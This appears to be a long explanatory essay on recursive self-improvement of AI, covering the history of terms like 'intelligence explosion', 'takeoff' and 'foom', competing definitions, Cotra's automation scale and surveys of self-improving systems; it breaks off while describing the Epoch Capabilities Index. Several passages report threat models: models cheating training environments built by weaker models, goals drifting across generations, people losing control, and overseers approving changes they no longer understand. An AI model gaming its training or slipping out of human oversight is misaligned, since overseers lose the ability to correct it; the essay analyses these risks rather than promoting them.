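# Recursive self-improvement of AI, and whether the idea of an intelligence explosion describes it

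## What the terms mean and how the usual story goes

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help to make better AI systems, which then help more. In 1965, before the phrase existed, the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would design still better machines and set off what he called an "intelligence explosion". Over the following decades, other writers added the terms "singularity", "seed AI", "takeoff" and "foom". Almost all of them were writing about machines that did not exist. AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors, and people use these older terms to describe it.

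Claims that recursive self-improvement (RSI) has begun, or that an intelligence explosion is near, can mean different things depending on who makes them. In June 2026, *When AI Builds Itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, used "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and said "We are not there yet". In his newsletter the same month, Clark called this the "maximalist" version and contrasted it with a "prosaic" one, in which the AI laboratories begin to see "a compounding speedup" of their own productivity. A laboratory could therefore truthfully say that it had achieved RSI in the prosaic sense but not in the maximalist one. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes both texts, along with 26 other publications that go back to Good.

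### The vocabulary, in the order it appeared

Good had predecessors. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes the mathematician Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" once they had begun to think. Good, who had been chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team, proposed a specific mechanism, in which machines design other machines. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, already wrote of an "explosion" that would come once a machine was good enough to design a better one.

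Later writers quote the version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

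People tend to leave that condition out when they quote the passage. An article on Gizmodo, for example, calls the passage "a simple and elegant proof" and replaces the condition with an ellipsis. Without the condition, "last invention" reads as a plain forecast rather than a claim about what happens if people keep control. Many people have also questioned whether an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky noted in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013).

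The next term was "singularity". In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge dates his first printed use of the word to a magazine column of January 1983, but the text people cite is his 1993 NASA symposium talk, *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Vinge (1993) pointed out that the mathematician John von Neumann had used the word in the 1950s for the accelerating pace of technology. Vinge narrowed it to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, a point past which existing models of the future no longer work. A singularity in this sense could happen without any AI improving itself. Vinge saw four routes to it: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human intellect.

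Yudkowsky made the machine that rewrites itself central to the story. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) takes as its default scenario a single "seed" AI, designed for self-improvement, that becomes superintelligent. LessWrong's wiki entry *Seed AI*, which credits him with the term, defines a seed AI as one that repeatedly rewrites its own source code without human intervention, perhaps from a very low starting level. Yudkowsky could point to one real program, Eurisko, by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. It consisted mostly of rules of thumb written as code, some of which spliced or mutated other rules, including the rules that did the mutating. When a new rule crashed, Eurisko discarded it and carried on. Yudkowsky called it the first truly self-enhancing AI but conceded that it had no general intelligence.

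He called the process "recursive self-enhancement" in that text. Cunningham traces "recursive self-improvement" to Yudkowsky's chapter *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2007). "Takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, was already in use in 2001, in a slow and a hard form. A slow takeoff took months or years. Yudkowsky's glossary put a hard takeoff at "days or hours", but a table in the same document put it at "weeks or hours", so the term was slightly imprecise from the start.

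In late 2008, Yudkowsky debated this with the economist Robin Hanson in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange, and its foreword defines "foom" as generally intelligent AIs improving their own capabilities very quickly. According to AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI safety, the word is roughly a synonym of "hard takeoff" and may imitate the sound of something expanding all at once.

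The philosopher Nick Bostrom gathered these ideas in *Superintelligence* (2014). In a passage reproduced on the reading site Bookmate, he credited Good as perhaps the first to state "the essential aspects of this scenario", but his own wording was more careful than Good's. He wrote that an early AI could design an improved version of itself, and that this recursive self-improvement (RSI) "might continue long enough" to result in an intelligence explosion, so it might also stop before then. The distinction between RSI and an intelligence explosion may be the most useful one in the inherited vocabulary, because someone can show that the first exists without showing that it leads to the second. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) similarly treats RSI as the mechanism, the intelligence explosion as the process and the singularity as the hypothetical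 end state.

### Shared words, separate definitions

Cunningham charted which of his 28 publications used which terms, and found that most terms were coined once and never reused. The few exceptions are "intelligence explosion", "singularity", "recursive self-improvement", "explosive growth", and a recent group that includes "software intelligence explosion" (very fast progress from better software alone) and "superhuman AI researcher". They do not include PASTA, Holden Karnofsky's 2021 acronym for AI that automates everything people do to advance science and technology. Nor do they include "adequacy", "parity" and "supremacy", the milestones that Ajeya Cotra proposed in April 2026.

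Cunningham chose the sample himself, and the chart is a better guide to which terms spread than to who used them first. He lists "singularity" under 1993, although Vinge had used it in print in 1983. He lists "slow takeoff" under a 2018 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, although Yudkowsky had written about it in 2001.

Writers have defined "singularity" in different ways. In 2008, Hanson used it to mean an overwhelming departure from earlier trends, after which the world economy might double every week to month. In 2019, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used it to mean machine intelligence or economic output that becomes unbounded in finite time. William Nordhaus, also an economist, defined it in 2021 as economic growth of 20 per cent a year. Steady growth of 25 per cent a year would meet Nordhaus's definition but not that of Aghion and his co-authors,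 because output would still be finite at any given time.

"Explosive growth" has also acquired two meanings. In 2021, Tom Davidson used it for gross world product growing by more than 30 per cent a year. In 2026, he and three co-authors used it for growth that is faster than exponential, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising, even if it is still low. The newer term ASARA, short for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation", also has two definitions, both from 2025 and from overlapping groups of authors. In one, the AI can substitute for any remote research worker at a leading AI company. In the other, it replaces every researcher with 30 equally capable systems that each think 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much thinking in total.

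### The usual story, part by part

Together, the inherited terms form a single story in which AI crosses a threshold of ability and then takes over the work of improving AI, which closes the loop. Progress accelerates, one system or laboratory pulls ahead of the rest, and AI ends up far above human level. Bostrom credits Good, which is fair for some of these parts, but others came later, and a few have changed their meaning.

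Good always set a threshold of ability that a machine had to reach, but he changed it over time. In 1959 the machine only had to be good enough to design a better one. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described reaching that point in stages. People would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby, and then, for a little more money, "the baby Newton and better". They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. By 1965 the machine had to surpass every human being at every intellectual activity.

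Even earlier, according to Zhang and colleagues, von Neumann had argued that automata below a critical size can only build automata simpler than themselves, while above that size the process "can become explosive". Yudkowsky set the threshold far lower than Good's 1965 paper did, and thought it prudent to assume that a self-modifying system could begin improving itself without any general intelligence. The choice of threshold matters when judging claims about current AI. In Good's best-known argument, the machine has overtaken all human researchers *before* the explosion starts, so a report that AI now does part of a laboratory's research does not yet satisfy his premise.

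Good also described a closed loop, though in his 1965 passage machines design other machines and none improves itself. Three years earlier, he had considered that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, "for example, by becoming larger". Self-improvement was a workaround for Good, but it became the definition of the whole process with the idea of a seed AI.

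Later definitions are stricter still. The GreaterWrong wiki entry *Recursive Self-Improvement* reserves the phrase for a system that improves its own ability to make improvements. It excludes human history on the grounds that people pass on knowledge and tools but have had the same brains for fifty thousand years. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys the types of self-improving software. As Zhang and colleagues summarize it, "weak" RSI improves a system's performance within a fixed method and runs into diminishing returns, while "strong" RSI improves the method of improvement itself. Zhang and colleagues judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong form. Someone who says that RSI has begun may well mean only that AI now helps people build AI.

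Readers are most likely to read too much into Good's account when it comes to acceleration. A note to the 1962 essay explains that by "explosive" he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". This compares the speed of progress with that of earlier progress, but does not commit him to each advance coming sooner than the last, let alone to growth without limit. Vinge did expect acceleration, with progress including the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". Yudkowsky then argued that a gradual course was improbable, since self-improvement "should either flatline or blow up", and only an exact balance of diminishing returns would produce anything in between.

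Yudkowsky added the idea of a single winner that leaves all rivals behind, which is absent from Good's 1965 passage. In Yudkowsky's 2001 scenario, the first self-modifying AI to pass the human level would have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". Good's 1962 essay also ends up with a single machine, but not because one defeats the others. Good thought it desirable that there should eventually be only one, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict, and he imagined an American and a Russian machine meeting at a summit and deciding to join together.

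Hanson's opening posts of 2008 challenged this idea. He asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company whose tools are so good at improving one another that it keeps them to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He then offered Douglas Engelbart's team as a real candidate. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computer tools could improve each other unusually well, led a skilled team on that plan, and in 1968 showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. His team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed without displacing much. Hanson attributed this to the thousands of small insights that useful tools need, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He also thought that the gains from farming and industry had been less concentrated among a few winners than those from some earlier innovations, mainly because information had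 become easier to copy.

Yudkowsky answered that Hanson's account left out "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of improvement. He thought that recursivity, together with the way early wins help produce later ones, explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. The Engelbart case is good evidence that tools that improve tools are not enough to give one team the lead. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the people who used Engelbart's tools did not become cleverer from one version to the next. According to AISafety.info, both men eventually expected very fast change, but they disagreed over whether it would be sudden and local or gradual and widespread.

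Good was emphatic but vague about the end state, saying that the explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way". In 1962 he had allowed for a ceiling, under which machines would remain "merely fantastically useful" for finding information and similar work, though he expected otherwise. The philosopher David Chalmers gave a rough standard in 2010: a superintelligence is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Muehlhauser (2012), in a reply to a critic of Chalmers, required only that a program "self-improve to vastly outperform humans". AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* defines an intelligence explosion more loosely still, as a rapid rise from a "relatively modest" level to a superhuman one. It adds that people usually imagine recursive self-improvement as the cause, but the definition doesn't require it.

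The parts of the story can also occur separately in practice, so evidence for one part is not evidence for the next. According to AISafety.info, Yudkowsky now thinks that ordinary improvement of AI by human researchers may produce a big enough jump for a takeoff before recursive self-improvement begins. Christiano considers an intelligence explosion "very likely" but still predicts a slow takeoff.

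### Three ways a concept can fail

An inherited concept may fail because people use one term for different things, as they do with "slow takeoff." In 2001, Yudkowsky used it for a takeoff lasting months or years. Christiano uses it for a continuous acceleration, spread across the economy or a large firm, that may eventually become extremely fast. Two people can therefore argue about whether takeoff will be slow while expecting the same events. Asking the speaker for a definition clears up the confusion, but newspaper headlines rarely include one.

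The terms can also imply things about the process that may not be true. "Explosion" suggests a reaction that feeds itself, "takeoff" suggests a distinct moment of departure, and "self" suggests one machine working on its own code. AI research could speed up without any such moment, through the work of many models and many people. AI could also keep helping to make better AI without progress speeding up. Suppose that each new model makes research 10 per cent faster than the last one did, but each further improvement takes 10 per cent more work to find. Every round of improvement then takes as long as the one before. An exact definition, such as the one by Aghion and his co-authors, does not settle whether real AI progress fits it.

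Finally, a concept may describe the outcome in terms that do not apply to it. Saying that machines leave human intelligence "far behind" makes sense only if people and machines can be ranked on a single scale. A system that is far better than any mathematician but worse than a competent office manager has no obvious place on that scale. Good avoided this problem by requiring superiority in every intellectual activity, but that requirement excludes machines that are superior in only most of them. The term "last invention" may not apply either. An associate editor of the volume containing Good's 1962 essay suggested in a note that some scientific problems might delay even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time, and that human scientists might keep an advantage where the clues come from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language. If so, people would still have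 things to invent after an intelligence explosion.

A claim that recursive self-improvement has begun, or that an explosion is near, breaks down into six questions. They are easiest to take in this order, because a later answer usually depends on an earlier one:

1. What is improving: a model, a piece of software, a laboratory or the whole field? And how much of the work do AI systems do?
2. By what measure is it improving, and does that measure track the ability to do AI research?
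3. Does the loop sustain itself, or does progress depend on ever more staff and computing power from outside?
4. What form does the growth have: steady, exponential, or faster than exponential?
5. How do the various scales of takeoff classify it, by length, by abruptness and by how many projects share in it?
6. What would the process produce, and is "far above human level" a meaningful description of that?

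## Deciding what is improving itself, and how much of the work AI does

At an event in October 2026, the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI had a working group list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement (RSI). Conitzer, a member of the group, recalls in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that it soon had to clarify what the term meant. One question is whether it counts as RSI if people still carry out some of the steps in building the next model while AI does the others and makes the whole process much faster, which Conitzer thinks is already happening. Another is whether it counts if AI does everything except that people have to keep supplying hardware or approving its proposals.

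These questions mix two independent choices, where to draw the boundary of the "self" that improves and how much of the work AI has to do. For example, a program could rewrite its own reasoning while a person approves every change, and a laboratory with no human researchers could produce a series of models, none of which altered itself.

### Where to draw the boundary

Salvaggio (2026) asks in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* what exactly the "self" is, and suggests that drawing a boundary around the system helps us work out what it can do. One way to find the boundary is to check what a single round of improvement changed and what stayed fixed.

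The smallest candidate is a single running program. Lermen says in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* that Yudkowsky meant this in 2008 when he described an AI "rewriting your own source code in RAM", the computer's main memory. The program changes its own algorithm while the hardware stays the same. Lermen gives the example of a model that identifies its working memory as too small for research and edits it directly. The model then uses the improved memory for everything it does, including its next edit. Lenat's Eurisko, whose rules mutated other rules, was a primitive version of such a program.

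Lermen argues that current AI systems can't do this because they have no special insight into their own workings. A model may well detect that it loses track during long tasks, but the cause is as opaque to it as it is to human researchers. Automated AI research might therefore consist mostly of what people already do: curating data, tuning parameters and improving the environments in which models train.

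Lermen considers a fast takeoff very likely if a program can inspect and edit its own workings, but less clear-cut if AI systems work on opaque successors through slower feedback loops. A program that understood how its own preferences were encoded might also be able to preserve them, whereas a model training a successor would face the same alignment problem people face now, and each generation could drift further from the original goals. The process could also go wrong because a new model might learn to cheat in training environments designed by a less capable one. Even so, Lermen expects automated research to speed up AI development substantially, and he thinks both routes lead by default to people losing control.

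Cunningham has a good case about how people used the term in 2007 and 2008. He quotes a 2007 talk by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, who defined a self-improving AI as one that "understands its own behavior" and can change itself. The idea is older, though. In Good's 1965 argument, machines design other machines. Self-understanding also comes in degrees. According to Zhang and colleagues, a language model with full self-understanding would have to recover and modify an adequate description of itself, including its parameters and the mechanisms that run them. They find only "quasi-introspection" in current models, which can monitor their own performance to some extent but show no sign of complete access to themselves.

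AI companies usually use "self-improvement" to mean that a line of models improves, rather than any single model in it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an AI that designs and develops its own successor. The older model does not change, but the new one may have different weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), architecture and training data.

Conitzer tried a small version of this himself. As an ordinary user, he asked a chatbot to train as large a language model from scratch as its environment allowed. The chatbot did so from that single prompt, which gave no real detail on how to proceed. When he asked it to improve the model, it tried and evaluated all kinds of changes, apparently with some success. The model was still not very good, which did not surprise Conitzer given how small it had to be.

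The demonstration is good evidence that a current system can carry out many of the steps on its own. It gives little reason to think the steps could repeat, because the small model was far too weak to build anything itself. Conitzer replies that AI companies have better models and far more computing power than he had, and that a few key algorithmic improvements might be enough for an AI to train something more powerful than itself. His experiment doesn't test that possibility.

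Agents that edit their own scaffold, the software around a model, fall somewhere between these two cases. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) calls this software the "harness" and includes in it the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), the tools, the memory stores, the skill library, the code that coordinates all this and the rules for when to stop. An agent can inspect and edit these directly, so the black-box problem does not arise. But the underlying model stays fixed, so better notes and tools may help the agent a great deal without making the model itself more capable.

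The boundary can also go around a whole laboratory. Clark (2026) puts it there in *Import AI 460*, where his "prosaic" version of RSI is a speed-up in the laboratories' own work. Almost everything inside this boundary can change, including the models, tools, staff and division of work, while money and chips still come from outside. This boundary best fits what AI companies are doing, but it makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from AI, since a laboratory that hires 500 more researchers will also tend to improve.

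Finally, the thing improving itself could be a group of agents. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which a group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. Anthropic measured how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance on its own and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, over 800 cumulative hours and with about $18,000 of computing. The part of this system that grew was the shared stock of findings. People supplied the problem and the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

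Salvaggio doubts that such a population can keep improving by itself. Its members are copies with the same training, and he thinks they will converge on the same ideas without more varied input. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list large collectives of agents as a possible path to superintelligence, but keep it separate from recursive improvement. This separation is sensible because a thousand agents, like the employees of a company, may together solve problems that no single one could, without any of them having built a better AI.

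### How much of the work must be automatic

The strictest definitions, including Anthropic's definition of full autonomy and Clark's "maximalist" version, leave nothing for people to do. Clark put the chance of such a system by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent. Both definitions concern what a system *can* do, so a system could meet them even if the company that owned it, out of caution, never let it build anything.

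Helen Toner, director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, makes a similar point in TechCrunch's *RSI is the new AGI*. She says that AI companies are using AI for as much of their work as they can, which differs from the "classic definition", under which the process needs no humans. Richard Socher, whose start-up Recursive Superintelligence has RSI as its explicit goal, says that AI would have to take over coming up with research ideas, implementing them and validating them.

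Toner's "classic definition" differs from what Lermen calls the original meaning. Hers depends on whether people are still necessary, while his depends on whether the program understands and edits itself. Both definitions have roots in the idea of a seed AI, which was supposed to rewrite its own code without human intervention. People who imagined a seed AI didn't have to say which condition mattered. They have to choose now, because large language models may come to do research without understanding themselves.

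At the other end, Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from the fact that people increasingly use AI to help with AI research and development, and treats this as a feedback loop that might, under certain conditions, produce an intelligence explosion. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) is just as inclusive, describing RSI on his blog as "when AI systems help train their successors". In this wide sense, RSI requires no particular degree of autonomy.

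Definitions also become less strict as people repeat them. Scientific American described Anthropic's essay as being about systems that build their successors "with little human input". That phrase would cover five researchers directing a million agents, even though the agents would not be fully autonomous. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, avoided the problem by calling RSI "a continuum", according to TechCrunch, though he added that the industry had not yet reached what people usually mean by the term.

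### A scale for the space in between

If AI's share of the work is a continuum, it helps to define thresholds along it. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, proposed three in her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She imagines removing either the people or the AI from a field and compares how much progress would remain. AI reaches "adequacy" in a field when the field could make at least some progress without people. It reaches "parity" when losing the AI would slow the field more than losing the people would, and "supremacy" when the field would progress faster without people.

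Suppose a laboratory advances at a speed of 100 with both researchers and AI, and would advance at 30 without AI. If work would stop without the researchers, AI is still below adequacy, even though it has more than tripled the laboratory's speed. If the laboratory would advance at 5 without the researchers, AI is adequate. Above 30, AI has passed parity, and above 100 it has reached supremacy, because the researchers are now slowing the work down. Cotra had earlier defined the "full automation" of AI research as the point at which firing the leading company's entire technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25 per cent, which in this example means a speed of more than 75 without the researchers.

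How much AI helps people is therefore a different quantity from how much it could do without them. Cotra illustrates this with farming. Without tractors and other machines, harvests would probably fall by well over 90 per cent, but the machines would produce nothing without people to operate them. At the other extreme, a chess computer playing alone now wins more games per dollar than one with a human partner, who can do no better than agree with every move.

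In April 2026 Cotra thought that AI research had probably not reached adequacy. She expected that if teams of agents replaced all the human researchers and engineers, they would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But she was not certain, because tens of thousands of agents writing huge amounts of bad code might still advance the field slightly over several years. This is unlikely to be tested, since no company would hand its research over to AI that could only just manage it. Adequacy, the lowest mark on the scale, is therefore the hardest to observe. Cotra guessed that AI research would pass it within a couple of years, reach parity a couple of years later and reach supremacy within another year. The last estimate depends on automation greatly accelerating research, which her definitions do not guarantee.

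The scale also shows that the strict definitions, Anthropic's and Toner's, leave out speed. A system that took twenty years to build a slightly better successor without human help would meet both definitions, but it would only be adequate in Cotra's sense, and a company with ordinary researchers would easily overtake it. A claim that full RSI has arrived therefore leaves open how fast the AI works without people, compared with people who have the same AI.

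Cotra applies the same three marks separately to AI production, by which she means chips, chip factories, the makers of their equipment, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI systems. Separating the two answers one of the working group's questions. An AI that does all the research but depends on people for hardware may have reached supremacy in AI research while still being far from adequacy in AI production.

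### What existing self-improving systems do

Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, about three quarters of them posted in 2026. They sorted the papers by what the system improves: its behaviour while in use (393 papers), the model itself through further training (340), the evaluator that decides what counts as better (318), or the research process (139). The remaining 60 deal with theory, limits and safety. They also found that in nearly all the work, an automatic signal such as a test suite scores each change and people audit the outcome. Systems that generate, check and apply their own improvements with no human review are rare in every category.

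Chen and colleagues caution that their survey covers only a sample of the research. One person did the classification, and the most advanced work is visible only to the extent that AI companies choose to publish it. The survey is therefore a better guide to academic research than to how far the leading laboratories have got.

The simplest systems improve only their answers. In Self-Refine, a method from 2023, a language model writes a draft, criticizes it and revises it. The model's weights don't change, so the benefit disappears when the task ends. Zhang and colleagues report that the gains level off after a few rounds, and that models without outside feedback often make their reasoning worse when they revise it. In other systems, a model generates examples and then trains on them, so the improvement lasts. This risks model collapse, in which successive generations of models trained on AI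 output gradually lose the variety of the original data.

Other programs, such as STOP, Gödel Agent and the Darwin Gödel Machine, can rewrite their own scaffold, the code that organizes their work. The last two are named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, which may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change is beneficial. Practical systems have dropped the proof requirement and rely on test scores and other estimates. According to Zhang and colleagues, even the Darwin Gödel Machine depends on outside benchmarks and on evaluation criteria that people designed.

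A few systems do AI research or something close to it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's Auto-Research uses groups of agents to train language models. So far it has mostly found minor improvements to a model about the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Karpathy said in March that this was not yet "novel, ground-breaking" research. TechCrunch reports that a machine-learning agent from the start-up Disarray won 28 medals in a recent competition on Kaggle, a site for data-science contests. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has found faster ways to multiply matrices, the basic operation in neural networks, and has improved circuits in production chips. These gains can help build AI, but AlphaEvolve itself does not change.

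Genewein and colleagues describe several ways the loop could run. AI can speed up research, which makes it possible to run more AI systems that are faster and perhaps more capable, and these speed up research again. AI can also select or create better training data for the next generation, and they think this is plausibly already happening with "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. On the wide definition, RSI could therefore be under way at a company where AI has never proposed an experiment.

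Whether an improvement loop works or stalls depends mostly on the quality of its evaluator. Chen and colleagues write that "every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment." They rank the possible signals from formal verifiers, such as programs that check proofs, down to a model's opinion of its own work, and find that loops using higher-ranked signals improve more. Self-training does well in mathematics and programming, where a machine can check the answer, and worse elsewhere.

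Two experiments with research agents fit this pattern. The Claude agents that recovered 97 per cent of the gap had a numerical score to aim at. Kirgis and colleagues, whom Salvaggio cites, ran a test without one. They gave agents the research questions behind unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS 2026 conference. The agents had to design the experiments, run them and evaluate the results, and the researchers who had written the papers then graded the work. The agents coped with the engineering but did not take in feedback or give up on approaches that had plainly failed. Kirgis and colleagues presented this as early evidence from two case studies, which are too few for a general verdict, but the results suggest that the agents had trouble judging their own progress without a score.

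Chen and colleagues build their own definition on this. They reserve "open-ended" RSI for systems that modify both themselves and the criteria or machinery of improvement, with no fixed external standard. They call everything else "bounded self-refinement". By that definition, a laboratory with no human researchers would still be doing bounded self-refinement if its AI kept working towards benchmarks that people had fixed in advance.

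### Is the wide sense too wide?

If AI only has to help build better AI to count as RSI, one could object that nearly every technology has done the equivalent. Blacksmiths used their tools to make better tools, and for decades engineers have used computers to design the next ones. Limiting the term to AI excludes these cases arbitrarily, because they involve the same kind of loop. On this view, saying that RSI has begun tells us little.

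Clark's prosaic version requires a bit more: a speed-up that compounds. This helps, but improvements in chips compounded too. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grew about 1.5 times a year for six decades, and engineers relied on computers for much of that time without anyone concluding that computers were improving themselves. Toner similarly notes that programmers moved from machine language to assembly language and then to compiled languages, each further from the workings of the computer, but a person was still "running the show".

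The narrow sense has the opposite problem. No system in Chen and colleagues' survey or in Anthropic's essay clearly meets Lermen's definition, so anyone who adopts it can truthfully say that RSI has not begun, and could keep saying so even as AI took over all of AI research. Lermen himself expects rapid progress from automated research, so he does not mean to reassure anyone. He rightly wants to keep arguments about one process from being applied to another. For example, Yudkowsky's case for a fast takeoff assumed a program that could see and edit its own reasoning, so it does not automatically apply to a company where language models write most of the code.

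The wide sense is still more useful, as long as nobody treats meeting it as an achievement, because it identifies a loop that exists and leaves open how strong the loop is. AI also differs from a compiler, the program that translates a programmer's code into machine instructions. A better compiler still only compiles, but a better language model may go from writing the code to also debugging it and then running the experiment, so the share of the work that needs a person can shrink from one generation to the next. People can measure whether that share shrinks, and how far, and use Cotra's scale to describe the result.

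### Five cases

The table applies four of the definitions to five cases. Three of these resemble real systems, and the last two are hypothetical.

| Case | AI helps build better AI, which helps more (wide) | A laboratory's speed-up compounds (prosaic) | AI can build its successor unaided (full autonomy) | A program rewrites its own reasoning (narrow) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent rewrites its scaffold, and the model and benchmark stay fixed | Yes | No | No | Partly |
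| A chatbot trains a much weaker model from one prompt | No | No | No | No |
| AI writes most of a laboratory's code, and people choose the research | Yes | If the gains compound | No | No |
| AI does all of a laboratory's research, and each model trains a better successor that it cannot see into | Yes | If the gains compound | Yes | No |
| A program understands and rewrites its own algorithm, and a person approves each change | Yes | If a laboratory's gains compound | No | Yes |

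The coding agent is the hardest to classify. It edits part of itself, the scaffold, and if this makes it a better programmer, it will be better at the next edit. But most of its ability lies in the model, which it does not change. Lermen's definition concerns the algorithm that does the thinking, and people can reasonably disagree about how much of that algorithm is in the scaffold.

Conitzer's chatbot was autonomous and needed less human help than the laboratory in the third row, but it fails every test. What it made was not a successor in any useful sense. An impressive demonstration of autonomy may therefore have little to do with RSI, while a model's routine work, such as cleaning up training data for the next model, may count.

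Most public arguments are about the third row. Anthropic is an example of it, by Clark's account. He believes prosaic RSI has started at the company, mainly because it merges far more code than it used to, though he calls the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive. Toner would say this is not RSI at all.

Each of the last two rows meets only one of the two definitions, full autonomy or the narrow sense, so neither definition is simply a stricter version of the other. Lermen's arguments about fast feedback and preserving goals apply to the program in the fifth row but not to the automated laboratory in the fourth. Concerns about people losing their place in the process apply first to the laboratory.

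The "no" for full autonomy in the fifth row also depends on people actually judging the changes they approve. Conitzer compares their position to that of a judge who has to decide on bail after an opaque AI system has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges already tend to defer to fairly simple software on a familiar question, people are unlikely to resist a superhuman AI that argues for a change to an even more capable one. They might go on approving changes they no longer understood, and by Toner's standard the process would then no longer need a human, even though it still included one.

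## Choosing a measure of capability

A claim that something is exploding is a claim about a quantity. It is clear which quantity to measure for a population or a debt, but not for intelligence, and Ord gives two reasons why. People disagree about how to rank AI systems by intelligence, and even an agreed ranking wouldn't show how far apart the systems are. The same progress can therefore look steady or explosive depending on the measure.

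### Ranking AI systems

Researchers mostly work without a definition of intelligence. They test systems on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks related to some ability, and record what fraction of the tasks each system solves. Many in the field feel that human-level performance in most of these abilities would amount to artificial general intelligence. Ord reports that the AI researcher François Chollet took a different view in 2019, seeing intelligence as the ability to learn a wide variety of skills efficiently. On this view, capability should be measured per unit of input. The inputs could include training data, knowledge built in from the start, and the computing power used in training or in answering.

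The two views can rank the same systems in opposite orders. Suppose one model solves 90 per cent of a set of problems after training on ten trillion words, and another solves 70 per cent after training on ten billion. The first model is more capable, but the second may well be more intelligent by Chollet's standard, because it learned to solve most of the problems from a thousandth of the text. A company that improved its models only by giving them more data could report rising capability for years without the models becoming any more intelligent in Chollet's sense.

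Even after choosing to measure capability, people must decide how much each skill counts before they can rank systems. That decision matters more when comparing AI with people than when comparing successive models from one company, because a company's new model usually beats its old one at nearly everything.

### From a ranking to a scale

A claim about speed needs a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no such scale. He accepts that a higher benchmark score is evidence that a model is better, but the score doesn't show how much better. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is not 50 per cent better than one who gets 4.

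Ord uses chess as an example. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength in the Bradley-Terry model, where the ratio of two players' strengths equals the odds that one beats the other. By the usual convention, a lead of 400 Elo points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. If a program gains 400 points every five years, its rating rises in a straight line, but its odds against an opponent that never changes grow exponentially, from even to 10 to 1, then 100 to 1, then 1,000 to 1. Papers that contrast "linear" progress in chess with faster progress elsewhere may only be comparing a logarithmic measure with one that isn't logarithmic.

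Lewis grants that the odds of winning are the natural measure for games like chess, where being good is nearly the same thing as winning, but not for most other work. A model that beats another at 999 out of 1,000 coding problems is not a thousand times better at programming. He has doubts even about chess. The best engines would never lose to a person, so their odds are infinite, but they are hardly infinitely better at chess. They would never lose largely because they never make a clear mistake.

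### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organization Epoch AI, gives each model a single score. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, counts 37 benchmarks in it. Epoch assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

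The number a describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. If a is 1, a model two units above the benchmark scores 88 per cent and a model one unit below it scores 27 per cent. Epoch finds the values of C, D and a that best fit the results of all the models on all the benchmarks at once.

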